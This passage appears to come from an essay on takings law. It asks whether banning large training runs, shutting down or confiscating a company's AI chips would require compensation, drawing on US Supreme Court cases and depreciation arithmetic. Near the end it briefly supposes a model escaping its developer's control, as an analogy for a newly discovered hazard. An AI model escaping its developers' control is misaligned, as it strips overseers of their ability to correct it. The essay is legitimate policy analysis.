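Most restrictions leave the owner some economic use of the property, so the total-loss rule in *Lucas* doesn't apply. Courts then use the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. They weigh the restriction's economic impact, how far it upsets the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. On the last factor, a regulation that spreads burdens widely is easier to defend than one that resembles a physical invasion. The railway company that owned the terminal lost because it could go on using the station as before, and the Court would not treat the airspace above it as a separate property that the city had taken completely.

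Suppose the company paid $3 billion for its 100,000 chips, or $30,000 each, and the government then makes one of three orders.

**A ban on runs above a threshold.** The company may still do smaller runs, forecast the weather or sell the chips. Say that their market value falls to $2.4 billion:

$3,000,000,000 − $2,400,000,000 = $600,000,000, or 20%

If the forbidden runs are dangerous, Waldron and the libertarians would mostly say that the company has lost nothing it was entitled to. The same follows from Honoré's account if "harmful" means harmful in fact. If "harmful" means unlawful, and no existing standard covered the runs, the company has lost a liberty. Under US law the company would probably get no compensation in either case. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court ruled against a brickmaker who said that a Los Angeles ordinance had cut the value of his land from $800,000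 to $60,000.

The company's best argument would be that it could not have foreseen the threshold. Barge owners made a similar argument against a rule requiring double hulls. The trial court found that they could not reasonably have anticipated the rule when they built or bought their vessels (Environmental Law Reporter, 1998), but that finding settled only one of the three factors.

**An order to shut the chips down** stops the weather forecasts as well as the dangerous runs, so the rule that nobody may endanger others doesn't by itself justify the whole order. The government would need a further reason, perhaps that it can't tell from outside which calculation the chips are doing. Libertarians would object strongly, and Epstein, who wants the law to protect use as firmly as possession, would probably want the company compensated. A strict exclusion theorist would still have to say that the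 company has kept the core of its ownership.

The result in an American court is hard to predict. If the company can sell the chips to someone who may run them, it has not lost everything. If nobody may run them, they are worth little more than scrap, and the court would have to decide whether Scalia's rule about land extends to machines. In the Second World War the government closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for more urgent work. The Supreme Court found no taking, even though the mines endangered nobody.

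A temporary shutdown has a peculiar effect on chips. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, partly because the land would recover its value when the halt ended. Chips wear out and better ones replace them. If they have a useful life of five years and lose value evenly, a two-year shutdown uses up two-fifths of what the company paid:

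$3,000,000,000 × 2/5 = $1,200,000,000

The company would never get those years back, so a court that reasoned about the chips as if they were land would underestimate its loss.

**Confiscation.** On every position, confiscation takes something the company had. Honoré's right to security applies directly, and so does *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). In that case, a federal scheme to keep raisin prices up required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, in one year without any payment. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes goods, just as when it takes land. It distinguished this from Scalia's remark about personal property, which concerned regulation, because people don't expect officials to carry their goods away, even though they may expect new rules about them.

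The government would owe the chips' market value on the day it took them. If their value declined evenly, that would be $1.8 billion after two years. The government might try to avoid paying by relying on *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which Virginia ordered the destruction of diseased cedar trees to save nearby apple orchards. But chips endanger nobody when they have no power, while the trees spread disease just by standing there.

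### Calling a use forbidden after the fact

If a government says dangerous training was "never part of the title", critics can object that it could say the same of any use it wanted to ban without compensation. Kansas banned the making of alcohol in the 1880s, and its brewers lost their claim for compensation in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), even though they had bought their breweries when brewing was lawful. It is hard to believe that owning a brewery had never included the freedom to brew beer. If a state can say so afterwards, a constitutional promise of compensation protects very little.

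Scalia answered that the state cannot create the limit by announcing it. South Carolina had to identify principles that already prohibited the house. It could not just declare the house contrary to the public interest or recite the old maxim that people must use their property without injuring the property of others. This puts the burden of proof on the state, as Montana's Right to Compute Act does. His answer restrains legislatures better than it restrains judges, who can find after the fact that an old principle covered a new use.

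Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the result in *Lucas* but not all the reasoning, wanted to ask what owners could reasonably expect. He admitted that this test tends to be circular, because if owners' expectations depend on what courts allow, "property tends to become what courts say it is". But he thought it was only partly circular, because expectations also rest on rules and customs that everyone can recognise. He also considered nuisance law too narrow for "a complex and interdependent society". That seems right about AI, since judges developed much of nuisance law for smoke, smells and noise between neighbours.

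Asking what has changed since the owner bought the thing protects better against abuse. The earthquake fault was already under the plant when the owner bought it, and the owner would have had to accept that the site was dangerous if a geologist had pointed out the fault that day. In Kansas, voters had changed their minds about drinking. This difference would remain even if the ban applied to everyone, since Kansas forbade non-owners to brew too.

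Evidence that a particular model is likely to escape its developer's control would be like finding the fault. The government could then say with some confidence that the company was never free to continue, even if both had thought otherwise. A threshold of 10^26 operations is different because it also stops large runs that would have been safe, which the company was free to carry out. The government may still be right to impose the threshold, and under *Penn Central* it probably wouldn't have to pay. But it should defend the threshold as a reasonable restriction on a freedom the company had.
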